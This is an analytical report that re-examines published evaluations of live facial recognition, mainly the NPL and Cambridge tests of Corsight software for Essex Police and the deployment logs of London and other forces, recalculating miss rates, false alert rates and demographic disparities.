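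Das, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance*, tested four enhancement models on footage from an indoor dome camera. The test set had 1,581 camera images of 130 people. Without enhancement, the recogniser put the right person first for 62.6% of images. The table shows what happened with each model, first as published and then after further training on either artificially damaged photographs or real CCTV images:

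| Enhancement model | As published | Trained on artificial damage | Trained on real CCTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiSA-SR | 64.8% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| TSD-SR | 64.5% | 70.1% | 33.3% |
| CodeFormer | 57.7% | 59.2% | 40.2% |
| RestoreFormer++ | 59.5% | 67.5% | 62.8% |

Two of the four published models made recognition worse, and the other two improved it by about two percentage points, which could be chance. Training on real CCTV produced the worst results, probably because the sharp and blurred pictures were taken at different times and do not line up. A model trained on artificially degraded pictures can learn exactly how each blurred patch should have looked, but one trained on mismatched pictures may learn to replace the face with something else. Recognition accuracy with PiSA-SR was 3.2%, not far above the 0.8% expected from guessing among 130 people.

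Das and colleagues overstate their case when they call enhancement a necessary step before recognition. Even the best gain, 7.5 percentage points, may be inflated. They say they kept training and test people separate, but by their own count the training images cover all 223 people in the dataset, including the 130 in the test. The models may therefore have learned those particular faces. The study also used an older recogniser, and a newer one might benefit less from enhancement.

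The test cannot show whether enhancement causes false alerts, because everyone in it was enrolled and it used no threshold. This is a serious gap, since software that adds typical facial details could make strangers look more alike. Cuellar and colleagues mention a cruder form of enhancement, in which a police officer pasted features from sharp photographs onto a poor picture of a suspect before searching with it.

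### Separating the image from the threshold

Moving a system from a benchmark to real use often changes the threshold as well as the images. Salih, Chaabeni and Aït Oufroukh (2026), in *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control*, measured the two changes separately. Their small indoor drone obeys hand gestures only while it recognises its operator's face. They first tested the face recogniser on still images, and then on video that the drone sent back in flight:

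| Images | Threshold | Operator wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Still images | 0.18 | 0.32% |
| Video in flight | 0.18 | 7.3% |
| Video in flight | 0.55 | 35.1% |
| Video in flight, with smoothing over time | 0.55 to start, 0.45 to continue | 19.3% |

Most of the rise in the error rate from 0.32% to 35.1% came from a higher threshold rather than from the camera. At the same threshold, the change of images added about 7 percentage points, and raising the threshold added another 28. Salih and colleagues raised it deliberately, because a false match would give a bystander control of the drone, whereas a rejected operator only has to repeat a gesture.

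The two effects are not fully separate, though. Salih and colleagues do not report how often still images fall below 0.55. If few do, the higher threshold hurts performance only because the video has already lowered the scores.

The smoothing rule keeps the operator authorised until three frames in a row score below 0.45. It recovered about 16 percentage points, but it also authorised an impostor in 5.6% of frames, up from none without the rule.

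The 0.32% is less reliable than it looks because the test included only 76 still images of the operator, and rejecting one of them would have meant a rejection rate of 1.3%. The figure is an equal error rate, which estimates the point where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, and most of the roughly 13,400 images used to calculate it show other people. Even if the recogniser had accepted all 76 images of the operator, the true rejection rate could be almost 4%. Salih and colleagues say that the drone's video increased rejections 23-fold, but the real increase could be as small as twofold.

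All the results come from one operator and one drone, so the percentages do not apply to other systems, though some of the problems probably do. Two of the problems would not have appeared in a test on still images. In a separate test on the ground, the recogniser accepted 80% to 95% of frames when the operator stood up to 1.5 metres away, 37% at 1.75 metres and almost none at 2 metres. In flight, the software sometimes kept analysing the place a face had just left. Fixing this raised the share of authorised frames from 41% to 68%.

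### Does simulated damage predict real failure?

Simulated damage seems to predict the direction of errors better than their size. One reason is that testing faults separately can underestimate their combined effect. In the earlier example, same-person scores follow a normal curve with a mean three standard deviations above the threshold, and the system misses 0.13% of matches. If blur and a turned head each lower the scores by one standard deviation, either fault alone raises the miss rate to 2.3%. Adding the two increases predicts a miss rate of about 4.4% for a blurred, turned face, but lowering the scores by two standard deviations gives 16%.

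Results from Geradts suggest that blur and low resolution may not be the main problem. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the commercial system missed 13.2% of matches when the synthetic person appeared in a sharp everyday scene. Reducing the face to 64 or 32 pixels across, with added blur, noise and compression, raised the miss rate only to 17.1%, while simulated video raised it to 44.0%. The sharp scenes changed lighting, pose and surroundings. The image editor may also have changed the faces themselves, so some of the 13.2% could be an artefact of the simulation.

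This may also explain why the mugshots in the Bowyer group's experiment remained recognisable at six pixels between the eyes, far below the 32 that one vendor recommends. The mugshots were frontal and evenly lit, and a street camera that captured faces at six pixels would rarely capture them under those conditions.

Some evidence suggests that simulations can be useful on real footage. Geradts used simulated CCTV to calibrate likelihood ratios, then applied the calibration to SCface, a collection of real surveillance camera footage of 130 mostly Croatian people. It scored 0.020 on a standard penalty score where zero is perfect, practically the same as the 0.018 for a calibration trained on SCface itself.

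This worked only after Geradts adjusted each score for how closely the probe resembled 600 synthetic strangers. A variant that used only the 100 most similar strangers cut average misses from 53% to 30% on simulated video, but on the real footage it gave misleading support for a match in 4% to 7% of comparisons between different people. Choosing a method by its results on simulated video would therefore have led to a worse one for the real cameras. Geradts also picked the successful combination after comparing several, so it needs testing on other footage.

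Simulation is most useful for finding out which faults a product tolerates and for ruling out products that fail even under easy conditions. A recogniser that fails on a moderately blurred mugshot is unlikely to work on a moving pedestrian, but one that succeeds still needs a test with real cameras.

### Image quality scores as a gate

Many systems give each image a quality score and reject those below a limit. The score is meant to predict whether an image is good enough for recognition before anyone relies on the result. A tester can check this with an error-versus-discard curve, removing the lowest-scoring images a few percent at a time and recalculating the miss rate. The miss rate falls quickly if the score is informative and stays about the same if the score is no better than chance.

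Quality scores are less suited to preventing false positives. According to a NIST paper quoted in Wayman (2021), they mainly predict misses, because high match scores between strangers should result only from similar faces. A sharp picture of a lookalike will pass any quality check. However, similar faces are not always the cause, since Grother's slides show a tiny image scoring high against the wrong person.

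Evidence on how well quality scores predict misses is mixed. OFIQ, a free, open-source tool, gives each face image an overall quality score. *Image Quality and Demographic Variability* (Busch, 2026) reports that OFIQ performs best on NIST's error-versus-discard curves. According to Biometric Update's *OFIQ community reviews early results of biometric quality assessment tool*, OFIQ also predicted accuracy much better than the vendor's own quality score in an evaluation by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border databases.

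The US Department of Homeland Security tested the image-quality tool OFIQ with 16 commercial face recognisers and found it had "extremely limited utility" for the department's own uses, according to Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value extremely limited for its biometrics use cases*. The recognisers accurately matched faces that OFIQ had given very low scores, and rejecting those faces did not substantially reduce errors. Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, reports similar evidence from NIST and the UN refugee agency that poor scores do not always predict failed matches.

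These findings are compatible, because a score can be the best available predictor and still be of little use if modern recognisers succeed on most of the images it rates as poor. A filter designed for older software would then mainly reject usable images.

The right score also depends on the recogniser. Using the 2006 NIST vendor test, Phillips, Beveridge and Givens found in *FRVT 2006 Quo Vidas Face Quality* that one simple image measure could shift the estimated chance of a successful match from about 0.15 to 0.85, but its effect was not consistent across algorithms or between indoor and outdoor pictures. *TransFIRA+* (2026) describes a score trained for one recogniser. On BRIAR footage, its ranking of images had a correlation of 0.86 with how recognisable they were to that recogniser, compared with 0.50 for the best competing score. The comparison favours the custom score, because the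 same recogniser defined what counted as recognisable. Still, a buyer has reason to be wary of a general-purpose score that nobody has checked with the product being bought.

Even an accurate gate for rejecting poor images can lower a street system's reported miss rate without helping it find more people. Suppose 1,000 people on a watchlist pass a camera and the system misses 300. If a gate rejects the worst 250 images, 200 of which would have been misses anyway, the system misses 100 of the remaining 750, and its reported miss rate falls from 30% to 13%. But it now fails to find 350 people instead of 300, unless the camera gets a better image of some of the rejected 250 before they walk away.

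## Street trials with volunteers

Trials with volunteers avoid the problem with quality gates, because the testers know who walked past the camera. They can count everybody the system missed, including people whose faces it never captured.

The US Department of Homeland Security runs staged trials, which it calls rallies. According to Defense Daily, 575 volunteers walked through a mock checkpoint in Maryland in 2022 so the department could test four camera systems with ten recognition algorithms. Biometric Update's *DHS details 2022 biometrics rally focused on group face processing* explains the two rates the rallies produce. The true identification rate measures the camera and the algorithm together. The matching rate leaves out people whose faces the camera failed to capture. If a camera misses 5 of 100 people and the algorithm then fails on 1 of the other 95, the true identification rate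 is 94% and the matching rate is 98.9%.

Only 17 of the 40 combinations reached a true identification rate of 95%. The best reached 97.4%, short of the department's 99% goal, according to Biometric Update's *DHS biometric rally results show groups pose little challenge to effective matching*. The main source of error was the camera, not the algorithm, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally*.

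The Israeli company Corsight took part under the alias "Tioga", and Essex Police later bought its software. The force's *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) cites the rally as evidence of the software's accuracy and gives a figure of 99.8%. This is the matching rate, which excludes camera failures. With those failures included, no combination exceeded 97.4%, so they must have lowered Corsight's rate by at least two percentage points, even at an indoor checkpoint where people arrived in groups of two or four.

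### Volunteers in a real crowd

In July and August 2022, the National Physical Laboratory tested facial recognition in the harder conditions of busy streets, sending its 401 volunteers through the crowd at five live police deployments, four in London and one in Cardiff. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the trial, which London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police commissioned.

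Each volunteer wore a badge with a barcode and walked past the cameras about ten times. Staff scanned the badge for every walk to log who had passed and when. Volunteers could walk in pairs, chat, and wear sunglasses or a hat.

The police left the volunteers off the live watchlist because alerts on them would have interrupted the operation, so the testers saved the video and ran the software on it later. They added the volunteers' photographs to a watchlist of about 178,000 custody images to measure the true positive identification rate (TPIR). They removed those photographs to measure the false positive identification rate (FPIR), because any alert on a volunteer would then be false.

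They first tested NEC's NeoFace V4, which both forces were using. At its default threshold of 0.6, it recognised volunteers on 89% of their walks. Mansfield puts its false alert rate at about 1 in 6,000 for a watchlist of 10,000. An earlier version had recognised people on the watchlist 72% of the time, with a false alert rate of 1 in 1,000 for a watchlist of only 2,000 to 4,000. The improvement is large, although the older figures come from different deployments.

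In searches with the volunteers' still photographs, NeoFace ranked the right person first every time. Those searches used no threshold, so street conditions do not explain the whole drop from 100% to 89%. But some of the misses on the street were of a kind that a test on stored face images would not include. The software recognised volunteers under 20 on 83% of their walks, compared with 90% for everyone else. Those under 18 had all come on the busiest day, and Mansfield thinks taller people in the crowd hid some of them from the camera.

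### Replaying the video to Corsight

Saved video lets testers compare products on the same people in the same light. In March 2026, the National Physical Laboratory reported the results of running Corsight's Apollo 4 on the 2022 footage. At a threshold of 55, the setting Essex Police uses, its true positive identification rate (TPIR) was 89.3%, nearly identical to NEC's.

Corsight's false alert rate, scaled to a watchlist of 10,000, would be about 1 in 10,000, compared with NEC's 1 in 6,000. The difference could easily be due to chance, because only three volunteers set off false alerts with Corsight and seven with NEC.

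TPIR changed fairly little with the threshold, from 93.8% at 45 to 83.1% at 63. It also varied from day to day:

| Day in 2022 | Place | Volunteers | Walks | TPIR at threshold 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July | Oxford Street, London | 71 | 706 | 84.2% |
| 14 July | Oxford Street, London | 60 | 600 | 91.0% |
| 16 July | Oxford Street, London | 89 | 890 | 85.4% |
| 28 July | Piccadilly Circus, London | 136 | 1,350 | 93.3% |
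| 13 August | Queen Street, Cardiff | 45 | 442 | 91.2% |

The variation between days is statistically significant (p = 0.001). Crowding does not fully explain it, since the worst result came on the day with the smallest London crowd. TPIR varied by almost seven percentage points even on the same street, so a test on a single day could have given a noticeably different result. If other days varied as much as these five, though, TPIR on a sixth day would very probably have been above 77%.

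A replay cannot show how well Corsight works with the cameras of a force that buys it now, because the footage comes from the cameras that two police forces used with NEC's software in 2022.

### The Cambridge test

Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge tested Corsight on the cameras that Essex Police uses. In February 2025, 188 actors walked past the force's vans during a live deployment in Chelmsford. Essex Police published the results in March 2026. At the same threshold of 55, the system correctly identified only 50.7% of people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

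Chance cannot explain a gap of almost 39 percentage points. With 188 people, the standard error of the Cambridge figure is at most 3.6 points, however many times each actor walked. The result is also far below what the day-to-day variation in the 2022 footage would predict.

The table compares the laboratory's test with what Essex Police documents and press reports state about the Cambridge one:

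| | National Physical Laboratory | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 401 volunteers | 188 actors |
| Place | London and Cardiff | Chelmsford |
| Time of year | July and August | February |
| Weather | Bright and sunny | Not stated |
| Cameras | Two at each deployment, from the 2022 police trials | On Essex Police vans; model and number not stated |
| Reference photographs | Custody-style, taken the same day, no glasses | Not stated |
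| Instructions to walkers | Walk normally, but do not look down at a phone | Not stated |
| What counts as one trial | One walk, with the results from both cameras combined | Not stated |
| Software | Apollo 4 | Corsight; version not stated |
| TPIR at threshold 55 | 89.3% | 50.7% |

Only the differences in people, place, time of year and cameras are documented. How much each contributed to the gap is a guess, as is any other explanation for it.

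**Light and weather.** Lower light in February could have caused longer exposures and more blur. Essex Police's account of the two tests, *Live Facial Recognition*, states that environmental conditions affected recognition in both, but does not give the size of the effect in Chelmsford.

The laboratory's volunteers had the same hair, beard and make-up in their reference photographs as on the street, which must have made them easier to recognise. The Cambridge actors would have been harder to recognise if they supplied older pictures, but the researchers may equally have photographed them on the day.

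**Behaviour.** The laboratory told its volunteers not to look down at their phones, but the Cambridge researchers may not have given their actors this instruction. Jennings writes that the researchers studied how covered faces related to differences between groups, so some of the actors' faces were probably partly covered.

The laboratory counted a walk as a success if either camera produced a correct alert. If both cameras filmed every walker and each independently recognised 67% of them, at least one camera would succeed on 89% of walks. A tester who counted each camera separately would report 67% for the same system. This difference in counting could explain much, but not all, of the gap.

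NEC's improvement from 72% to 89% suggests that a new software version can change results a great deal. According to Jennings, the laboratory tested Corsight in May 2025, three months after the Cambridge test, so the two tests may have used different versions.

Mansfield points out that live software may have to skip faces or video frames to keep up with a crowd. In a replay, the software can take as long as it needs, so it need not skip any. It is unclear from the published accounts whether this affected either Corsight result.

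A small replay by Essex Police suggests the problem also occurred outside the Cambridge test. After a false alert in Southend in October 2024, the force reran the day's video with the threshold lowered from 55 to 40. According to Jennings, the system flagged the same five people and four more, who also appeared to be on the watchlist. One of the original five was the false alert, so the live system had found only four of eight apparent matches. In the laboratory's test, lowering the threshold from 55 to 40 made much less difference, raising TPIR from 89.3% to 95.4%.

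Eight people is a very small sample, and nobody confirmed the identities of the additional four. Still, if the Southend video had been like the laboratory's, the chance of missing at least four of the eight matches would have been about one in a thousand. This suggests that the cause was something about the Essex system, such as its cameras, its watchlist photographs or its software version at the time.

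Essex's independent data ethics committee advised the force to discuss the difference with both research teams together, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). An experiment would probably settle more than a discussion. If the Chelmsford video still exists, running it through Apollo 4 would show how much of the gap comes from the software version. Running the 2022 footage through the version Essex used in February 2025 would be a second check. Without an experiment, the Cambridge figure is the better guide to how the system performed in Essex in early 2025, because it comes from the force's own vans on one of its streets.

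### Counting people instead of walks

The laboratory's 401 volunteers made 3,988 walks, but they are not 3,988 independent pieces of evidence. Ten walks by one person involve the same face, the same height and usually the same hat, so if the software has trouble recognizing that person once, it probably will again.

The laboratory allowed for this by calculating a TPIR for each volunteer and then averaging across volunteers. The resulting standard error is 0.9 percentage points. If the walks had been independent, it would have been

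√(0.893 × 0.107 / 3,988) = 0.5 percentage points.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the 3,988 walks provide about as much information as 1,200 independent walks.

False alerts cluster even more clearly:

| Threshold | False alerts | People who set them off |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 27 |
| 50 | 21 | 10 |
| 55 | 7 | 3 |
| 60 | 2 | 1 |

The 48 false alerts at threshold 45 involved 27 people. If every walk had been equally likely to cause a false alert, they would have involved about 45 people.

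The laboratory's figures for each group also imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven false alerts at threshold 55. The estimate of 1 in 57,000 for a watchlist of 1,800 therefore depends heavily on whether she took part. It would have been about 1 in 200,000 without her, and about 1 in 33,000 if two people like her had taken part.

### What zero false alerts can show

At a threshold of 63, Corsight produced no false alerts at all. This does not mean that its false alert rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result:

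(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

This is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A test with no events in 100 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

The number of trials should be the number of independent ones. For the 60 Black women in the laboratory's test, the choice between people and walks changes the answer tenfold:

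| Unit | n | Upper limit, watchlist of 180,000 | Upper limit, watchlist of 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Walks, treated as independent | about 600 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

Police guidance suggests an FPIR below 0.1%. In the test, with a watchlist of 18,000, the software appears to meet this standard for Black women if testers calculate the rate per walk, but not if they calculate it per person.

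Counting people is the safer choice, although it is somewhat too strict. Strictly speaking, it limits the share of Black women who would set off false alerts in such a trial, and those women would not do so every time. At lower thresholds, volunteers who set off any false alerts did so on about two walks in ten. If that also held at 63, the upper limit on FPIR would be about 1% for a watchlist of 180,000 and 0.1% for 18,000, right at the guideline. (Dividing by ten for the smaller watchlist is itself an approximation.)

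The laboratory lists the expected FPIR at threshold 63 as less than 1 in 20,000 for a watchlist of 18,000. This is a reasonable best guess, since the estimate at threshold 60 was 1 in 20,000 and a stricter threshold can only reduce false alerts. But the test did not demonstrate it. By the rule of three, the rate could be as high as 1 in 13,000 even if all 3,988 walks are counted as independent, and as high as about 1 in 1,300 if the 401 people are counted instead.

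Smaller tests provide even less evidence. Essex Police tested the software on its own officers before its first deployment in August 2024, and Jennings reports no false positives at a threshold of 45. If 30 officers took part, for example, the true false positive rate with the watchlist used in the test could have been as high as 10%.

### Black men and white men

The laboratory divided its volunteers into six groups by ethnicity and sex, and found no statistically significant difference in TPIR between them at threshold 55 (p = 0.15):

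| Group | TPIR | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 94.3% | 1.4 |
| Asian men | 92.4% | 2.4 |
| Asian women | 89.2% | 2.3 |
| White women | 88.8% | 2.2 |
| Black women | 87.8% | 2.6 |
| White men | 86.5% | 2.1 |

Yet the difference of 7.8 percentage points between Black men and white men looks too large to be chance. Its standard error is √(1.4² + 2.1²) = 2.5 points, so the two groups are about three standard errors apart. If the testers had decided in advance to compare only these two groups, the probability of such a large difference arising by chance would have been about 0.2%.

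These groups stand out only because they had the highest and lowest results. Six groups make 15 pairs, and even if the software recognised all six equally well, the highest and lowest results would be at least two standard errors apart in about one test in three. A simple correction is to multiply the probability by the number of pairs. This gives about 3%, which is still below the usual 5% limit.

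So picking the pair after the fact does not fully explain why the laboratory's test found no significant difference. Another likely reason is that a standard analysis of variance assumes that individual results are equally spread within each group. But the published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points among Black men and between 16 and 20 in the other groups. Welch's version of the test, which allows for unequal spread, gives a p-value of about 0.02 on the same figures. Neither version is ideal, because nobody's TPIR can exceed 100% and many volunteers were probably at or near that limit. But p = 0.15 is not good evidence that the groups were recognised equally well.

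The results also do not show that the software itself recognises Black men more easily. More of the Black volunteers attended on 28 July, the day with the highest TPIR, and the laboratory notes that this contributed to the differences between groups. Comparing people who walked on the same day would be a fairer test.

In the separate Cambridge study, the system correctly identified Black actors about 10 percentage points more often than white actors at threshold 55, according to Jennings, and the researchers found the difference statistically significant. The laboratory found a difference of only 3.2 points between all Black and all white volunteers, with a standard error of 2.1, which was not significant.

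These results conflict less than they seem to. When a system recognises about half of the people it should, many scores are close to the threshold, so a small shift in scores has a large effect on the recognition rate. If scores follow a normal curve, a shift that changes the rate by ten points around 50% changes it by only about five points around 89%. The laboratory's 3.2-point difference is well within the margin of error of that five-point figure.

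Jennings writes that the Cambridge test showed no disparity in incorrect identifications. But Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although only one in four participants was. They quote the researchers as saying this was "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If everyone had been equally likely to be misidentified, the chance of at least four of the six being Black would have been about 4%. Six people are too few to estimate the size of any disparity, but the result does not support a claim that there is none.

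### The pause in Essex

Essex Police last used live facial recognition on 26 August 2025 before suspending it. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the public learned of the pause only in March 2026, from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator.

The force has given more than one reason for the pause. In its account of the two tests, it says it made the decision because of the Cambridge results, which it received three months before the laboratory's. Jennings also lists the pause among the responses to the Cambridge study, but elsewhere in the same document attributes it to three false alerts in nine days.

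The last of those three false alerts shows a limit of the laboratory's test. The watchlist contained a side view of a missing child, and the system matched it to someone else with a score of 75.46. No false alert in the laboratory's test scored above 61, but that test compared volunteers with custody photographs. None of the thresholds the laboratory listed would have prevented the alert in Essex.

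The force then changed its settings so that a face on the street must measure 60 pixels, up from 50, before the system tries to recognise it, and a face on the watchlist must be at least 100 pixels wide. The first change should prevent some errors on very small images, but the system will also miss anyone whose face never reaches 60 pixels. Corsight told the force it had changed the algorithm to reduce the differences between groups.

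The Cambridge researchers suggested setting the threshold below 55 to find more people. The laboratory considered the software equitable at 55, but not at 50 with a watchlist of 18,000. Essex Police asked Paul Taylor, the national Police Chief Scientific Adviser, to help interpret the results. Taylor advised against a threshold above 55, because the system would miss more offenders, and against one below 50 except in exceptional circumstances. The force could lower the threshold to 51, but Taylor thought identifying 1.7% more people was not necessarily worth a 0.23% increase in false alarms.

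That comparison makes a lower threshold appear to add far more false alerts than it would in Essex. The 0.23% appears to come from the laboratory's results with a watchlist of 180,000, while Jennings gives the force's average as 2,000. Scaled to that size by the laboratory's method, the increase is about 0.0026%, or one additional false alert for every 39,000 people who walk past. The benefit may also be larger than 1.7%. If scores in Chelmsford were as spread out as in the laboratory's test but centred near the threshold, lowering it to 51 would have identified about 4% more people. The overall number of false alerts is therefore a weak reason to stay at 55, though there may still be good reasons to do so, particularly if most of the additional false alerts would fall on Black women.

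Essex Police also confuses watchlist sizes on its website. It gives the chance of a false alert as below 0.2% and treats this as the same as a rate under 1 in 57,000, although 0.2% is 1 in 500. The 0.2% figure matches the laboratory's result for a watchlist of 180,000, and 1 in 57,000 is the laboratory's estimate for a watchlist of 1,800.

The force decided to keep the threshold at 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026. Corsight's system has since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match, according to a company announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. This result is encouraging on false alerts, but it doesn't show how many people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised. The force has changed its settings since both tests, and Corsight has changed the algorithm since the Cambridge test. The force would need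 to send volunteers past its cameras again to find out whether the system now recognises half of the people it should or nine in ten.

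## What the records of deployed systems show

Trials with volunteers are rare, so most of the public evidence about live facial recognition comes from the logs that police forces keep of their own deployments. These deployments have scanned millions of faces against real watchlists in all kinds of weather, but the logs record only alerts. If a wanted person walks past and the system does not react, the miss goes unrecorded.

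### What a log contains

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) has one row for each deployment in London. In Brixton on 27 February, for example, the cameras ran for 6 hours and 33 minutes with a watchlist of 17,409 and a threshold of 0.64. The system scanned an estimated 41,202 faces and raised 25 alerts. The police classed 24 as confirmed true and one as true but unconfirmed. They made 12 arrests, recorded some other outcome in three cases and took no action in ten.

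These figures are enough to estimate how often the system raises a false alert, but not to calculate the true positive identification rate (TPIR), because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past. On 17 July, cameras in Brixton captured 28,555 faces and the system raised 25 alerts. On 6 August, cameras at Leicester Square captured 28,189 faces and the system raised one. The threshold was the same and the watchlists were almost equal in size. Perhaps far more wanted people were in Brixton, or perhaps the Leicester Square cameras had a poor view and missed most of them, and the log is consistent with either explanation.

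The College of Policing tells police forces to record their true-positive identification rate (TPIR) and report it to the senior officer responsible, but neither the London log nor the Essex log has a column for it.

### 81% wrong or 0.1% wrong?

The Metropolitan Police ran ten trial deployments between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, describe the last six, which they observed from the control rooms. The system raised 46 alerts, of which they analysed 42:

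| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Operators did not believe the match, so nobody stopped the person | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but failed, usually because of the crowd | 4 |
| An identity check showed that the match was wrong | 14 |
| An identity check showed that the match was right | 8 |

Fussey and Murray wrote that only eight of the 42 matches (19%) were verifiably correct. Nobody checked the identity of the people behind another 20 alerts, so the share of wrong alerts was somewhere between 33% and 81%. The press reported the upper figure, saying that the technology was wrong 81% of the time.

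The police replied that their system made a mistake in only one case in 1,000. The news site Verdict explained that the police had divided the number of wrong matches by the number of faces scanned, not by the number of alerts. Both figures can be true of the same deployments. For example, if the cameras scanned 34,000 faces and 34 of 42 alerts were wrong, the error rate would be 81% of alerts and 0.1% of faces scanned.

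The 0.1% is the chance that the camera flags a passer-by by mistake. The 81% estimates how often the system is wrong when it alerts an officer to somebody. A privacy advocate told Verdict that the police's 0.1% figure was "hugely inflated and deceptive". That seems too harsh, because false alerts per person scanned is a standard measure, but the figure was a poor response to criticism about the quality of the alerts.

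Neither figure measures how many wanted people the system missed. A system can find 70% of the wanted people in a crowd and still be wrong in most of its alerts if wanted people are rare enough. The police's claim to identify 70% of suspects is therefore compatible with the 81%, although the news site DIGIT contrasted the two as if one disproved the other. Fussey and Murray mention that a trial in Berlin used watchlists of volunteers, which makes it possible to count misses. They could not tell whether the Metropolitan Police had considered doing the same.

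A more recent trial shows how far apart the two measures can be. By June 2026, the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces at London railway stations and received one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). So 100% of the alerts were wrong, but only 0.0003% of the faces caused a false alert. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September the trial had cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces without leading directly to an arrest. Either very few people on the watchlist used those stations while the cameras were on, or the system missed them.

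### Recent results

The Metropolitan Police's latest annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the number of faces and false alerts, and Jacques's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025) gives the total number of alerts. The force's 2026 log runs to 16 October. Essex Police had listed 16 deployments by mid-June 2026, apparently all since it resumed in April. Outside Britain, the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final totals for a trial that ran from 22 June to 31 October 2026.

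| Deployments | Faces | Alerts | Judged false | Share of alerts | Share of faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.5% | 1 in 300,000 |
| London, 2026 | about 4.6 million | about 2,880 | 17 | 0.6% | 1 in 270,000 |
| Essex, 2026 | 281,344 | 145 | 0 | 0% | none |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 3.1% | 1 in 153,000 |

The Metropolitan Police's false alert rate in London in 2024–25 was 0.0003% per face, the same as in the railway trial in June. False alerts made up 0.5% of all alerts in London and 100% in the railway trial, because the Metropolitan Police also had about 2,000 correct alerts.

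The improvement since 2019 is too large to be an artefact of counting, and even larger than tests of the software would suggest. The National Physical Laboratory's results for NEC's software imply about one false alert in 3,300 passes for a watchlist of 18,000, the size London now uses. The rate in the 2026 log is about 80 times lower. Much of the difference is probably because the police now use a threshold of 0.64, while the laboratory used 0.6. How many more people the stricter threshold misses can't be determined from the log.

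### Who decides that an alert was wrong?

Essex Police both runs the recognition system and judges whether its alerts are correct. It counts an alert as false if either the operator who reviews it or the officers who stop the person conclude that the system flagged the wrong person.

This matters most for alerts that nobody followed up. London's log has separate columns for unconfirmed true alerts and unconfirmed false ones. In 2026, the police put 49 alerts in the first column and none in the second. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) has the same columns, and its entry for one day in December 2025 lists two unconfirmed alerts out of 15 as true. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, says its observers saw people trigger alerts without being stopped, and that the police sometimes recorded these matches as true anyway.

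An operator's opinion is not a reliable substitute for an identity check. In the trials that Fussey and Murray observed, officers stopped 22 people because an operator thought the match was credible, and 14 of them were the wrong person. The software has improved so much since then that most of London's 49 unconfirmed alerts are probably right. Even if all of them were wrong, the share of false alerts in 2026 would rise only from 0.6% to 2.3%, or one false alert for every 70,000 faces. The share could be higher still if the police also classed some unchecked alerts as confirmed.

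The London log also contains clerical errors. Uxbridge on 1 October had one false alert among 12,308 faces, a rate of 0.008%, but the log lists it as 0.00008%. Bromley two days earlier had seven alerts and four arrests, but the log doesn't show whether any of the alerts were true or false. These errors hardly affect the annual totals, but figures taken from a single row are worth recalculating.

A correct alert may not be useful if the watchlist is out of date. Fussey and Murray found that the system sometimes correctly recognised people who were on the watchlist for a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with.

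Eight of the ten people whom London's system wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, which raises the question of bias. The police said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The sample was very small, but the claim about significance is doubtful. If every passer-by were equally likely to cause a false alert, the chance that at least eight of the ten would be Black would exceed 5% only if at least about half of the passers-by were Black. Only about one Londoner in seven is. The proportion was probably higher where the police put their cameras, but the log does not record it. The software may not be the only cause, since a watchlist with many Black people on it would also produce more false alerts for Black passers-by.

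### Checking the Essex figures

No false alerts in 281,344 faces is a good result. For watchlists of the size Essex uses, about 2,200 on average, the laboratory's estimate for Corsight implies about six false alerts. Excluding the one volunteer who caused most of the false alerts in that test reduces the expected number to fewer than two, with about a one in six chance of none. The force has also stopped the system from using very small faces, which may have helped.

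The Essex log has the same problem with unchecked alerts as London's. Officers made 118 "positive interventions" and one "incorrect intervention" after the 145 alerts. This leaves 26 alerts that apparently led to no stop, yet the force counts all 145 as correct. If all 26 were wrong, the false alert rate would be about one in 11,000 faces. The cause of the incorrect intervention is also unclear, because the log shows no incorrect alert that day. Officers may have stopped someone other than the person the system flagged, or they may have recorded a false alert in the wrong column.

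The published log does not show how many listed people the system missed, so it cannot settle the dispute over how many it recognises. The 145 correct alerts would mean about 18 misses if the system finds 89% of listed people, as in the laboratory's test, or about 140 if it finds 51%, as in the Cambridge test.

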